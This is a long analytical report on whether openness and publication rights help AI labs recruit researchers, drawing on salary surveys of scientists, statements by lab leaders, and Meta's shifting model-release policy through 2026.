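The largest of their studies, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), covered more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing at virtually any price, but over one third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for free. The life scientists varied just as widely, and *The Price of Silence* notes that some seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

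The people who care least about publishing are the most likely to want a company job. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Sauermann and Roach (2011) argued in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a working paper on life scientists, that many applicants will not take a pay cut to publish. A firm that wants the benefits of open science may have to pay them extra to write papers.

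This is hard to reconcile with Stern's result. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers looking for work, publishing is worth nothing to 35, $20,000 a year to 45, and $200,000 a year to the other 20. If closed firms have 30 jobs to fill, they can hire entirely from the first 35 and pay no premium. If they have 60 jobs, they must pay $20,000 extra, and if they have 90, they must pay $200,000 extra. The premium depends on how much the last person they need to hire values publishing, so the average preference doesn't determine it.

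Only about a tenth of Stern's offers banned publishing, so by this reasoning those employers should have paid almost nothing extra. They may have paid more because his biologists, many of them at leading research institutions, cared about publishing more than most, or for some other reason, such as the jobs being closer to a product. About ten such offers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

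By the same arithmetic, as more AI labs stop publishing, they have to recruit researchers who care more about publishing, and the pay premium they offer should rise. A lab that stays open can then choose from the researchers who value publishing most, and may get a larger discount on their salaries than it did when every lab was open.

### Currency or contribution

Roach and Sauermann also asked scientists why they valued publishing and compared the answers with the extra pay each scientist would want for giving it up. Those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the labour market wanted less extra pay than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. This was true even among scientists who rated publishing as equally important.

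The likely explanation is that money makes up for a lost career benefit better than it makes up for having a result kept secret. In the 2014 study, too, scientists put a higher price on publishing the more they cared about peer recognition and contributing to society, and a lower price the more they cared about money.

*The Price of Silence* suggests that a firm may keep saving money on scientists who believe in open science, even if the discount is temporary for those building a reputation. Scientists who want recognition might accept patents instead of publications if their peers come to admire patents, but patents are a poor substitute for scientists who care about disclosure itself. The paper calls these ideas preliminary, and a survey of people at the start of their careers can't establish them.

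These findings support part of the distinction between principle and career benefit, but the difference is one of degree. The scientists who wanted to advance knowledge named a higher price for giving up openness, and most people who name a price would presumably accept it. Only those who refused at virtually any price responded as if they would not trade openness for money, and even they were answering a question about a hypothetical job.

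### What AI researchers have told surveys

No study seems to have put a price on publishing in this way for AI researchers. There is little survey evidence on their views of any kind. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a University College London survey carried out in summer 2024, reported in March 2025 that there had been very few attempts to understand AI researchers' attitudes.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early survey of 524 people who had published at the top AI and machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 68% thought that AI safety, broadly defined, deserved higher priority. Those views can conflict with the norm of openness, because a researcher who fears misuse has a non-commercial reason to withhold some models. The survey is dated, since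 it came out before ChatGPT and before the weights of powerful language models were widely available.

The survey's sample is also biased toward people who publish, because it was drawn from conference authors. It tends to miss researchers whose employers stopped them from publishing and those who never cared to, so it probably overstates how much the profession as a whole values papers.

According to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), over 90% of the machine-learning researchers who responded wanted at least some openness in peer review. Offered closed, partly open and fully open rules for releasing reviews, a third of respondents wanted to release the reviews of every submitted paper. Another 56% wanted to release those of accepted papers and let authors decide when a paper is rejected. But only about 27% supported releasing all rejected manuscripts.

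Support was therefore weakest where openness could hurt the author. When a rejected manuscript is public, later reviewers can see that others have turned it down, and competitors can see an unfinished idea. Academics in the older surveys similarly endorsed sharing but hid work in progress. Respondents may also have been the people who felt most strongly about the subject. Open reviewing requires an employer to give up very little, and someone can favour public reviews without objecting to a company keeping its model weights private.

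A 2025 poll by the website YouCongress asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction, and they were split, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Because the question concerns such an extreme case, the poll provides little evidence of what researchers think about ordinary releases of model weights. It does show that expert support for open weights has limits, and that even in this case there was no consensus for a ban.

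### From biologists to AI labs

One reason not to apply a discount of 13% or 25% directly to an AI lab is that Stern asked about permission to publish in journals, and AI researchers can also win credit with code. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how norms in AI research have changed, contrasts academics, who mainly use code to get papers published, with industrial researchers, who see it as a way to build their own credibility and earn money for their employers. If a popular software library can make a researcher's name, she may need papers less than a biologist does. A lab could then restrict publication and keep some of the discount by letting her release tools. None of the studies of biologists measured how much salary scientists would give up for the right to release code or model weights.

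A biologist who cared a great deal about publishing could stay at a university and do similar work with similar equipment. In AI, companies have most of the computing power for the largest experiments, so some researchers with a strong taste for science may join a company to use it. Company labs would then employ more people who care about publishing than the surveys of PhD students suggest. This is a guess based on the finding that students who head for industry care about resources as well as pay.

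What scientists say in surveys may also differ from what they would do. The scientists surveyed lost nothing by saying they would turn down a higher salary, and someone who has never had a large offer may not know how she would respond to one. Stern's data have the great advantage of coming from real offers, but those offers alone don't show how much more pay a biologist would have needed to change her mind.

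Pay is the largest difference. The average salary in Stern's data was about $62,000, and 20% of that is $12,400. Nobody knows whether researchers would give up a fixed sum or a fixed share of their income to publish. A researcher with a $1 million offer would give up little more than 1% of it if the sum is fixed, but $200,000 if the share is fixed. Economists have some reason to expect a fixed share, because people usually spend more on what they enjoy as they get richer, and a scientist who is already wealthy can afford to turn down money. But labs that pay so much may attract people who care a lot about money, and Sauermann and Roach found that such people put a lower price on publishing.

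The comparison is also harder because Stern recorded whether an offer included stock options but not what they were worth. That was reasonable when salary was the main part of the offer, but at an AI company the stock may be worth far more than the salary.

Some of these differences suggest that AI researchers would give up more salary than the biologists did, and others suggest they would give up less. The biologists' discount is therefore best treated as evidence that some scientists will accept lower salaries to be able to publish, but as weak evidence of how much an AI researcher would give up.

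### Weak on average, strong among a few

The variation among scientists probably carries over to AI labs better than the size of the discount does. Take a lab with 100 researchers who each earn $500,000. Suppose 70 would give up publishing for nothing, 25 would want a 10% raise, and five would leave whatever the lab offered. In a staff survey, most researchers would say they don't mind giving up publishing. The lab could satisfy the 25 for $1.25 million a year. But if each of the five is worth $5 million a year more than the best available replacement, losing them would cost $25 million a year, or 20 times as much.

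Scientists' preference for publishing matters only if those who care most about it are also hard to replace, and there is some evidence that they are. In the surveys, scientists who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions put a higher price on publishing. Stern's explanation was that science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. A few excellent researchers are first most of the time, so permission to publish is worth more to scientists who expect to be among them. In a preliminary check, he found that biologists who attracted higher offers across the board were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing (correlation 0.24).

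That correlation is modest, and a PhD student's opinion of her own ability is a poor predictor of what she will achieve. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that more able scientists tended to go into basic research at universities, but found no such pattern in industry. If the same is true in AI, the best researchers at a company lab may not be the ones who most want to do publishable work.

The surveys also suggest that allowing publication does not make the best scientists cheap to hire. Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. For a lab competing for famous researchers, the main benefit of openness is that they will consider the job at all. A study of average wages could easily miss this benefit because it records the salaries firms offer but not the candidates who never applied.

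Firms could respond by choosing whom to hire or who may publish. *The Price of Silence* points out that a firm can keep its results secret cheaply if it hires scientists who don't care about publishing, though its staff may be less able. A large lab might try to avoid that problem by letting a few stars publish and keeping everyone else's work secret. This would be easier for a mathematician who works alone than for someone training a large model, whose paper may also reveal the methods of dozens of colleagues.

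## What lab leaders have said about openness as a way to recruit

Salary data and surveys cover the researchers' side of the bargain. Lab leaders have also explained what they hoped to gain from openness, sometimes to recruits or investors and sometimes to each other. These statements are evidence of what they intended, but a leader who praises open science in front of researchers may only be advertising, so a private email between founders deserves more weight than a conference speech.

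### LeCun's three conditions

In 2013 Mark Zuckerberg wanted Yann LeCun, then a professor at New York University, to join a new AI lab at Facebook. According to Heikkilä's Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, LeCun agreed on three conditions: he would keep his university job, he would not move to California, and the lab would publish its research results. Zuckerberg accepted all three.

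LeCun told this story twelve years later, as he was preparing to leave the company. The first two conditions are easy to confirm, because Meta's staff profile *Yann LeCun* lists him in New York with a part-time professorship at the university. The third is harder to check, because although FAIR did publish its work for years, it might have done so without a promise if Zuckerberg already thought publishing was good for the company.

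The third condition, the promise to publish, was also much vaguer than the others. LeCun would have known at once if Facebook had ordered him to move to California, but his account of the agreement gives no end date for the promise and no rule for deciding when a delay or an exception would break it. He asked for public research results, which need not include code or the weights of a commercial model. The promise also affected hundreds of researchers who joined after it was negotiated.

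LeCun was in a strong position to ask for openness because competition for AI researchers was already fierce. Zuckerberg travelled to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to recruit them. But he offered more than openness. LeCun remembers Facebook as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche", where money was clearly not going to be a problem. We can't tell from his account whether he would have accepted the same promise from a lab with a small budget.

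Joelle Pineau, who joined FAIR in 2017 and later led it, wrote in a tenth-anniversary post (Meta, 2023) that the lab's "dedication to responsibility, openness, and excellence" first drew her there, along with the promise of working with the best researchers in the world. Among the things that made FAIR special, she named its brilliant people, its culture of openness, "and most importantly: the freedom to conduct exploratory research". The post was partly an advertisement, and Pineau's job included attracting staff.

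That ranking is more informative than her praise for openness, because she had good reason to put openness first in a post celebrating open research. It also fits Stern's study of biologists, in which lower pay was more clearly linked to the right to continue one's own research than to permission to publish. Some of what recruits liked about FAIR may have been the freedom to choose their problems, which a lab can offer without publishing anything.

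### Apple drops its ban

Apple at first banned its AI researchers from publishing, to protect anything that might end up in a product. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban made it harder for Apple to attract top talent and led some people to doubt that the company was at the cutting edge. The year before, Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had told Bloomberg that Apple was "off the scale in terms of secrecy", according to Cult of Mac.

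In December 2016 Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at NeurIPS in Barcelona that the company would start publishing. Its first paper came out later that month. Engadget guessed in *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) that recruitment was the "most likely" reason. SiliconANGLE reported in *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) that Salakhutdinov himself wanted publishing to help Apple attract and keep researchers.

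This is better evidence than a leader's general praise for openness, because Apple changed a rule that it had reasons to keep. But Salakhutdinov announced the change to a hall full of possible recruits, so the announcement was itself a recruiting pitch. Apple also had difficulties besides secrecy. Cult of Mac mentioned other reports that some AI students stayed away because Apple's privacy policy meant it didn't collect the user data they wanted to work with.

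Apple's change was also limited. It would publish only work it considered safe to disclose, and it did not promise to release its software or models. A secretive company can get some of the recruiting benefit this way without giving up much, since it still decides which papers competitors will read.

The pressure on Apple seems to have come largely from people who did not work there. Hirschman's exit and voice are open only to members of an organization, so they don't cover researchers who never apply. Such researchers can still influence a lab that needs them because it is trying to catch up, as Apple was, but they have less influence over a lab that already has the staff it wants.

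### Zuckerberg's explanation to investors

On Meta's February 1 earnings call (Meta, 2024), Zuckerberg acknowledged that some people wondered how the company benefited from giving away the results of its research and expensive computing. He said Meta believed deeply in open source, and then set out its "strategic benefits".

Zuckerberg's first argument for openness was that outsiders improve the models, making them safer and cheaper to run. His second was that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's innovations into its products. His third was that researchers and developers prefer open systems with many users, so openness "helps us recruit the best people". He called this a very big deal for any company that wants to lead in a new technology.

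Zuckerberg was defending an expensive policy, so he had reason to list every benefit he could think of, and he gave no hiring figures. His statement is still useful because it concerns models and software, while the studies of biologists concern papers. Releasing weights may add little to a researcher's publication list, but Zuckerberg thought people would join Meta to build something many others would use. A researcher can take pride in a model that thousands of programmers have downloaded, even if she never writes a paper about it.

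He also told Meta's investors that releasing the models did the company little harm. Other open models would be available anyway, he said, and Meta would still have to do a lot of work to turn its own into products, so giving the models away didn't make those products much less distinctive. In terms of the earlier model, he was arguing that B, the yearly gain from openness, was large and C, the yearly loss to rivals, was small.

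If openness saved a company $200 million a year in hiring costs and releasing a mediocre model lost it $20 million a year in business, the release would be an easy decision. But if the next model could earn $2 billion a year from customers who would otherwise use it for free, the same hiring savings would cover only a tenth of the loss. Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons for openness would therefore have weakened if Meta's models had become much better than other open models, or if Meta had decided to sell access to them. Meta did later turn to closed models, which is compatible with the reasons he gave investors.

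### Sutskever's email

On January 2, 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI. Hassabis had noticed that Musk, Sam Altman and others at OpenAI were giving interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He warned that their approach might be very dangerous and linked to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?"

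Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led much of its research, replied with his view of the blog post. The post discussed the risk of a hard takeoff, in which an AI system's abilities grow very suddenly. The concern was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who has enough hardware build unsafe AI.

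Sutskever accepted much of this argument. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for "recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were also on the thread. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduced it from the documents in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

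What Sutskever wrote deserves more weight than anything Zuckerberg or Salakhutdinov said in public, because he had no recruit or investor to impress and was writing to colleagues who already agreed with him on much. He described openness as useful for hiring and also expected it to end.

The email is limited evidence because it gives one founder's opinion, and Musk's one-word reply doesn't show which parts he agreed with. Sutskever gave safety as his reason for ending openness and did not mention profit. Some researchers who wanted to publish might have accepted that reason if he had explained it to them.

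A researcher who had only heard the founders' interviews could easily have thought that openness at OpenAI was permanent. Suppose she took a job there for four years at $100,000 a year less than she could earn elsewhere, expecting to publish throughout. If the lab stopped her from publishing after two years and she stayed for all four, she would have given up $400,000 for two years of publishing, twice the yearly price she had agreed to. A founder who expects to restrict publication can tell recruits, who can then ask for more money. If he doesn't tell them, they accept a larger pay cut than the promise is worth.

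OpenAI (2024) released the email in a post replying to Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fortune (2024) summarised the emails as evidence that Musk had approved of not always sharing the science. The main text of OpenAI's post ended its quotation with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment. Those words did not support OpenAI's argument that it had been faithful to its mission, but the company did not conceal them, because a footnote led to the email.

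When the case reached trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt was arguing for his client, and he was talking about promises to a donor. Researchers who joined because of the founders' interviews would have an even harder time proving that anyone had made them a definite promise.

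### Liang Wenfeng in public and in private

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has defended openness more fully than most lab heads. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a journalist asked him how DeepSeek could protect itself if it gave its innovations away. The company had recently published a design that sharply reduced the memory its models needed, and competitors could copy it.

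Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's real protection as its team, whose members had learned things through their work that competitors could not learn from a paper. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that technical people get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that it earned respect and gave a company a "cultural attraction".

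Liang may not have meant that openness attracts recruits. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025, translated his phrase as "soft power", which could mean appeal to customers, foreign engineers and the Chinese public. He also said that hard problems are what attract the best people. His remark about accomplishment is clearer because it concerns how technical staff feel about their work. If a company's main asset is its team and openness makes the team happier, giving away a design may be a sensible way to keep the people who can produce the next one.

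DeepSeek could also easily afford the policy because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the lab, and he had no immediate plans to raise money from anyone else. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved away from open source, Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source."

By 2026 DeepSeek had outside investors. According to Momentum Works (2026), it raised 50 billion yuan in May, 40% of it from Liang himself. In July someone leaked what appeared to be a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and the investors. He has not confirmed that it is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) described the viral comments as "widely attributed" to him and reported that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round days after they spread. State-owned media also reported on the transcript,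 so it is probably authentic, although the translations may contain mistakes.

If the transcript is authentic, it shows how Liang explained openness when he did not expect researchers to hear him. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) includes a version in which he said he saw no benefit in closed models. He said that releasing DeepSeek's models would not reduce its revenue because outsiders would find it very hard to run them as cheaply as DeepSeek did. He was even willing to help competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot. He did not mention recruitment among these reasons.

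Liang discussed retention separately from openness. He called the stability of his team the company's "only core interest" and said that the risk of losing people had fallen substantially because the recent financing gave them valuable share options. He also said that employees worked little overtime, had half their time free for their own ideas, and shared a goal that mattered more to them than money. Investors would want to hear about revenue, so his silence on recruitment is only weak evidence that he no longer thought openness helped with it. But the options seem to have reassured him more than DeepSeek's reputation for openness did.

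His commitment also sounded slightly less firm. In 2024 he said DeepSeek would not become closed. In the transcript, he said he thought it would continue to open-source and that its strongest model "may also be open-sourced". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open. The softer wording may come from the translation, or from his caution about models that don't exist yet.

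Liang also told investors that the shortage of AI researchers was temporary, because companies can train new people quickly. If he is right, researchers will find it harder to keep any lab open, since their influence depends on how long a lab would take to replace them. DeepSeek's openness would then depend mostly on Liang's opinion of it.

### What closed labs offer

Labs that keep their work secret can still make researchers an attractive offer, often in large part because of their computing power. Liang told his investors that Chinese researchers lagged behind American ones mainly because they had fewer chips and could run fewer experiments, which slowed their development. By that reasoning, a young researcher may learn more at a closed lab with plenty of hardware than at an open one where she waits weeks to use it. She may leave the closed lab a better scientist, though with less work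 to show outsiders.

LeCun knows the attraction of resources well. When he joined Bell Labs in the 1980s, his boss told him, "You don't get famous by saving money." Google used a similar argument on Hassabis before it bought DeepMind. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* retells a story from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, in which Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told him he could spend the best years of his career building up resources on Google's scale, or use Google's and start the real work immediately. Hassabis accepted Google's offer, and was later disappointed by how much control he lost. A promise of resources can be as hard to enforce as a promise of openness, because the company that pays for the computers also decides how they are used.

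A lab's mission can attract people too. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He estimated that his stake in OpenAI was now worth about $7 billion, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shares to give him, so he could hardly have counted on that money when he joined.

Sutskever was recalling a decision from about ten years earlier, and he had a large financial stake in the company whose mission he was defending. His 2016 email makes his account more believable. He was willing to give up a huge salary for OpenAI's mission while thinking it acceptable to stop sharing the science. A lab could have become secretive and still appealed to him, at least, as long as he believed in its purpose.

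Researchers who join now can see from the start what the shares are worth. ITWeb reported that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's work on its Gemini models, announced he was moving to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said he looked forward to working with its "exceptional team". Google and OpenAI both keep the weights of their best models private, so he can't have moved in order to release such models openly. Meta had recruited LeCun with a promise of openness, but by 2025 it was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to try to hire people from its competitors. LeCun told Heikkilä that "the future will say whether that was a good idea or not".

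Closed labs can also recruit on the quality of their research, since people who join may work with excellent colleagues and read results that outsiders will not see for years, if ever. When several leading labs stop publishing, researchers can learn what one of them has found only by joining it, so secrecy can itself attract curious people.

Before accepting a job, a candidate can learn about an open lab from its papers, which show what problems its staff choose and whether junior researchers get credit. At a closed lab, she has to rely on interviewers, friends and the reputations of people who already work there. That may be enough for a well-known researcher with former colleagues at every lab, but a student with few contacts takes a larger risk. If she dislikes the place, she may leave without any public work to help her find another job.

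Apple's change of policy, Zuckerberg's explanation to investors and Sutskever's email make it very likely that leaders believed openness would help them hire. Sutskever expected openness to be temporary from the beginning, and Zuckerberg's reasons depended on Meta losing little by it. None of them said how many people had joined because of openness, and they may not have known. LeCun made openness a condition of joining FAIR, but FAIR also offered him money and freedom, so his hiring doesn't show what openness would have achieved on its own.

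## Meta from 2013 to 2026: how its release policy was made, reversed and partly restored

Meta is the best case for testing how much power researchers have over a lab's openness, because its policy has moved in both directions. For years it openly released more than any other large American AI company. It then withheld its best models, and in 2026 it began to release some of them again. Mark Zuckerberg had the final say throughout, but several people who had argued for openness left during this period.

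### The open years and the Llama 2 debates

FAIR published its papers from the start, as LeCun had asked before he joined in 2013. It also released much of its software. Heise's *FAIR* lists among the lab's open work PyTorch and Dino, a model that learns to interpret images without human labels. Facebook earned its money from advertising, and a rival could not win many advertisers by reading a paper on image recognition. Openness did little harm to the company in those years, so we can't tell from them whether researchers could have defended it.

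A FAIR team, largely in Paris, built the first Llama language model, which Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and its licence prohibited commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Meta's leaders then had to decide whether to let companies use Llama 2. LeCun said in 2026 at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that the leadership debated the question every week, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Meta released the weights in July 2023. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission.

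This is the best evidence that a researcher influenced Meta's release policy. LeCun could not release the model himself, but he took part in the meetings and could try to persuade a chief executive who was undecided. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and nobody knew whether an open model would mostly win over developers or mostly help competitors. A trusted scientist's opinion may decide the matter when an executive thinks a release could gain or lose the company $100 million, but probably not when he is sure it will lose $2 billion.

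LeCun's influence may also have been smaller than his story suggests. He told it three years later, and Zuckerberg may have been inclined to release the model anyway, especially since the first Llama had already leaked. Bosworth, a senior executive, also supported openness, so the case for it did not depend on researchers alone. LeCun's account includes no threat to resign, so he seems to have won by argument. We can't tell what he would have done, or what Meta would have lost, if Zuckerberg had refused.

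### Zuckerberg's commercial case

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1. By "open source" he meant that anyone could download the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, does not accept Llama as open source, partly because Meta did not disclose the model's training data.

He repeated some of the reasons he had given investors in February, including his view that releasing a model gave away no great advantage. He added that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on another company for AI in the same way. He also wrote that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to its models, a point Fortune (2025) cited a year later when his position seemed to be changing.

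The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation from sceptics, that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to disrupt the companies ahead of it. Both explanations can be true, because a company that is behind and sells no models loses little by giving one away.

Zuckerberg listed recruitment among the benefits to Meta in his remarks to investors, but not in the letter. He also had not promised to release everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would withhold a model if a change in its abilities made releasing it irresponsible. A researcher who read these statements carefully would have expected openness to last only while it suited Meta.

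### New leaders and a failed model

Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, again with open weights, but they disappointed many developers. Critics accused the company of gaming a popular chatbot ranking, because it had entered a different version of the Maverick model from the one it released. LeCun later told Heikkilä that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

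A separate product group, not FAIR, had built Llama 4. Its failure still damaged the case for openness, because Llama was unlikely to become an industry standard if developers preferred other models. Pineau, who still led FAIR, announced that month that she was leaving. Heise reported that her reasons were unclear.

Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leaders. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Particle.news' *Zuckerberg Outlines Personal Superintelligence Plan in New Meta Superintelligence Labs* described a hiring spree in which some offers exceeded $1 billion, which suggests that Meta was not counting on openness to keep salaries down.

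Inside the new division, Zuckerberg set up TBD Lab to build Meta's most capable models. LeCun said at VivaTech that it was meant to connect FAIR with the group that made Llama, but that it drew FAIR into pursuing short-term goals. In an August 2025 memo, Wang wrote that FAIR's ideas should feed into TBD Lab's large training runs. Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief scientist of the whole division, while LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR and now reported to Wang.

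The new leaders were less committed to releasing open weights. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed setting Behemoth aside and developing a closed model instead. The discussions were preliminary, and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval.

On July 30 Zuckerberg published a statement on superintelligence, or AI much more capable than people. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he told analysts that Meta had never released everything and that his thinking had not changed much. But he said that some models were now too large for most outsiders to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors.

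His remark to analysts is the more informative of the two. A year earlier he had written that releasing a model gave away no great advantage, and now he worried that it might. Both the safety and competitive concerns may have been sincere, but LeCun could have done little about either. LeCun might have disputed how dangerous the models were, but he had no special authority on how much they would help Meta's competitors.

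### Extra review at FAIR, and the job cuts

Meta then tightened its publication policy as well. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that FAIR's papers would need an additional review before publication. Two people familiar with the matter described the new rule, and six said some members of FAIR saw it as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta was pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

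The changes bothered LeCun so much that in September he talked to colleagues about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. He may have had grievances besides the review. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* linked his discontent partly to Zhao's appointment, and he also disagreed with Meta's focus on large language models.

A Meta spokesperson replied that research was a main pillar of the new division and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". This is consistent with the report, because an extra review can delay or discourage papers without banning any. Without figures on how many papers Meta delayed or rejected, we can't tell how severe the rule was.

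In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected FAIR and product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

The cuts are important evidence about researchers' bargaining power, because Meta was paying some of its researchers to leave. It may still have feared losing others, but the people it most wanted to keep now worked in TBD Lab. Many of them had come from companies that kept their models closed, and they had accepted jobs at Meta in mid-2025, when its openness was already in doubt.

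LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. He had reasons besides publication. As far as anyone has reported, Meta did not withdraw the review rule to keep him.

### Muse Spark arrives without its weights

On April 8, 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the new division's first model, but did not release its weights. Anyone could use the model through the Meta AI app and website, but only selected partners could build it into their own software through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's competitors, which ordinary customers could use through an API.

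Meta's technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gave no reason for withholding the model's weights. Meta came closest to giving one in its text for the general public, reprinted in Brand Spur's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which described the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products". Meta also said it hoped to open-source future versions.

The technical announcement does suggest a possible commercial motive. Over nine months, Meta had rebuilt its methods for the first stage of training, and it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Anyone with the weights could have studied the model's design, which was part of that improvement. Meta also withheld the number of parameters, which it had still not published three months later, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* (2026).

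Safety may have been part of the reason Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context", and some of the protections were filters running on Meta's own computers. Anyone who downloaded the weights could have run the model without those filters. But Meta did not say that this was its reason.

*Life After Llama*, an article about Meta's change of strategy, reported that Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, and trailed competitors in coding. So Meta closed its models while it was still catching up, which is when Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning favoured releasing them.

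Meta still shared code after LeCun left. When the journalist Steven Levy remarked at VivaTech that people no longer saw Meta as a champion of openness, LeCun pointed to PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning framework that Meta developed.

### The partial return

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models" now that the new division was "up and running". Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day and promised to release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the outlet had already reported this plan in April, when Meta released the first Muse Spark as a closed model.

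| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Withheld |
| By August 10 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Withheld until October 15 |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Released |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Withheld, with no decision announced |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Withheld |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 | Released |
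| November 9 | Muse Ember | Withheld |

Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay was that open models helped to prevent what he saw as the greatest danger, control of superintelligence by a few companies or governments. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, because he expected open models to account for a large share of global AI use. At the time, Chinese companies were well ahead in open models.

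Zuckerberg's argument about power does not always require open weights. He wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI, and a free app provides that while the company keeps control of the model. He presented Meta's closed assistant as part of the same plan. The argument about Chinese competition fits the decision better, because people who want to run a model on their own computers can't use an app instead.

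Outsiders saw other motives. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support (*Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, 2026). Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

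Glimmer was a modest release. It has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and Meta trained it on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Mixpeek lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions.

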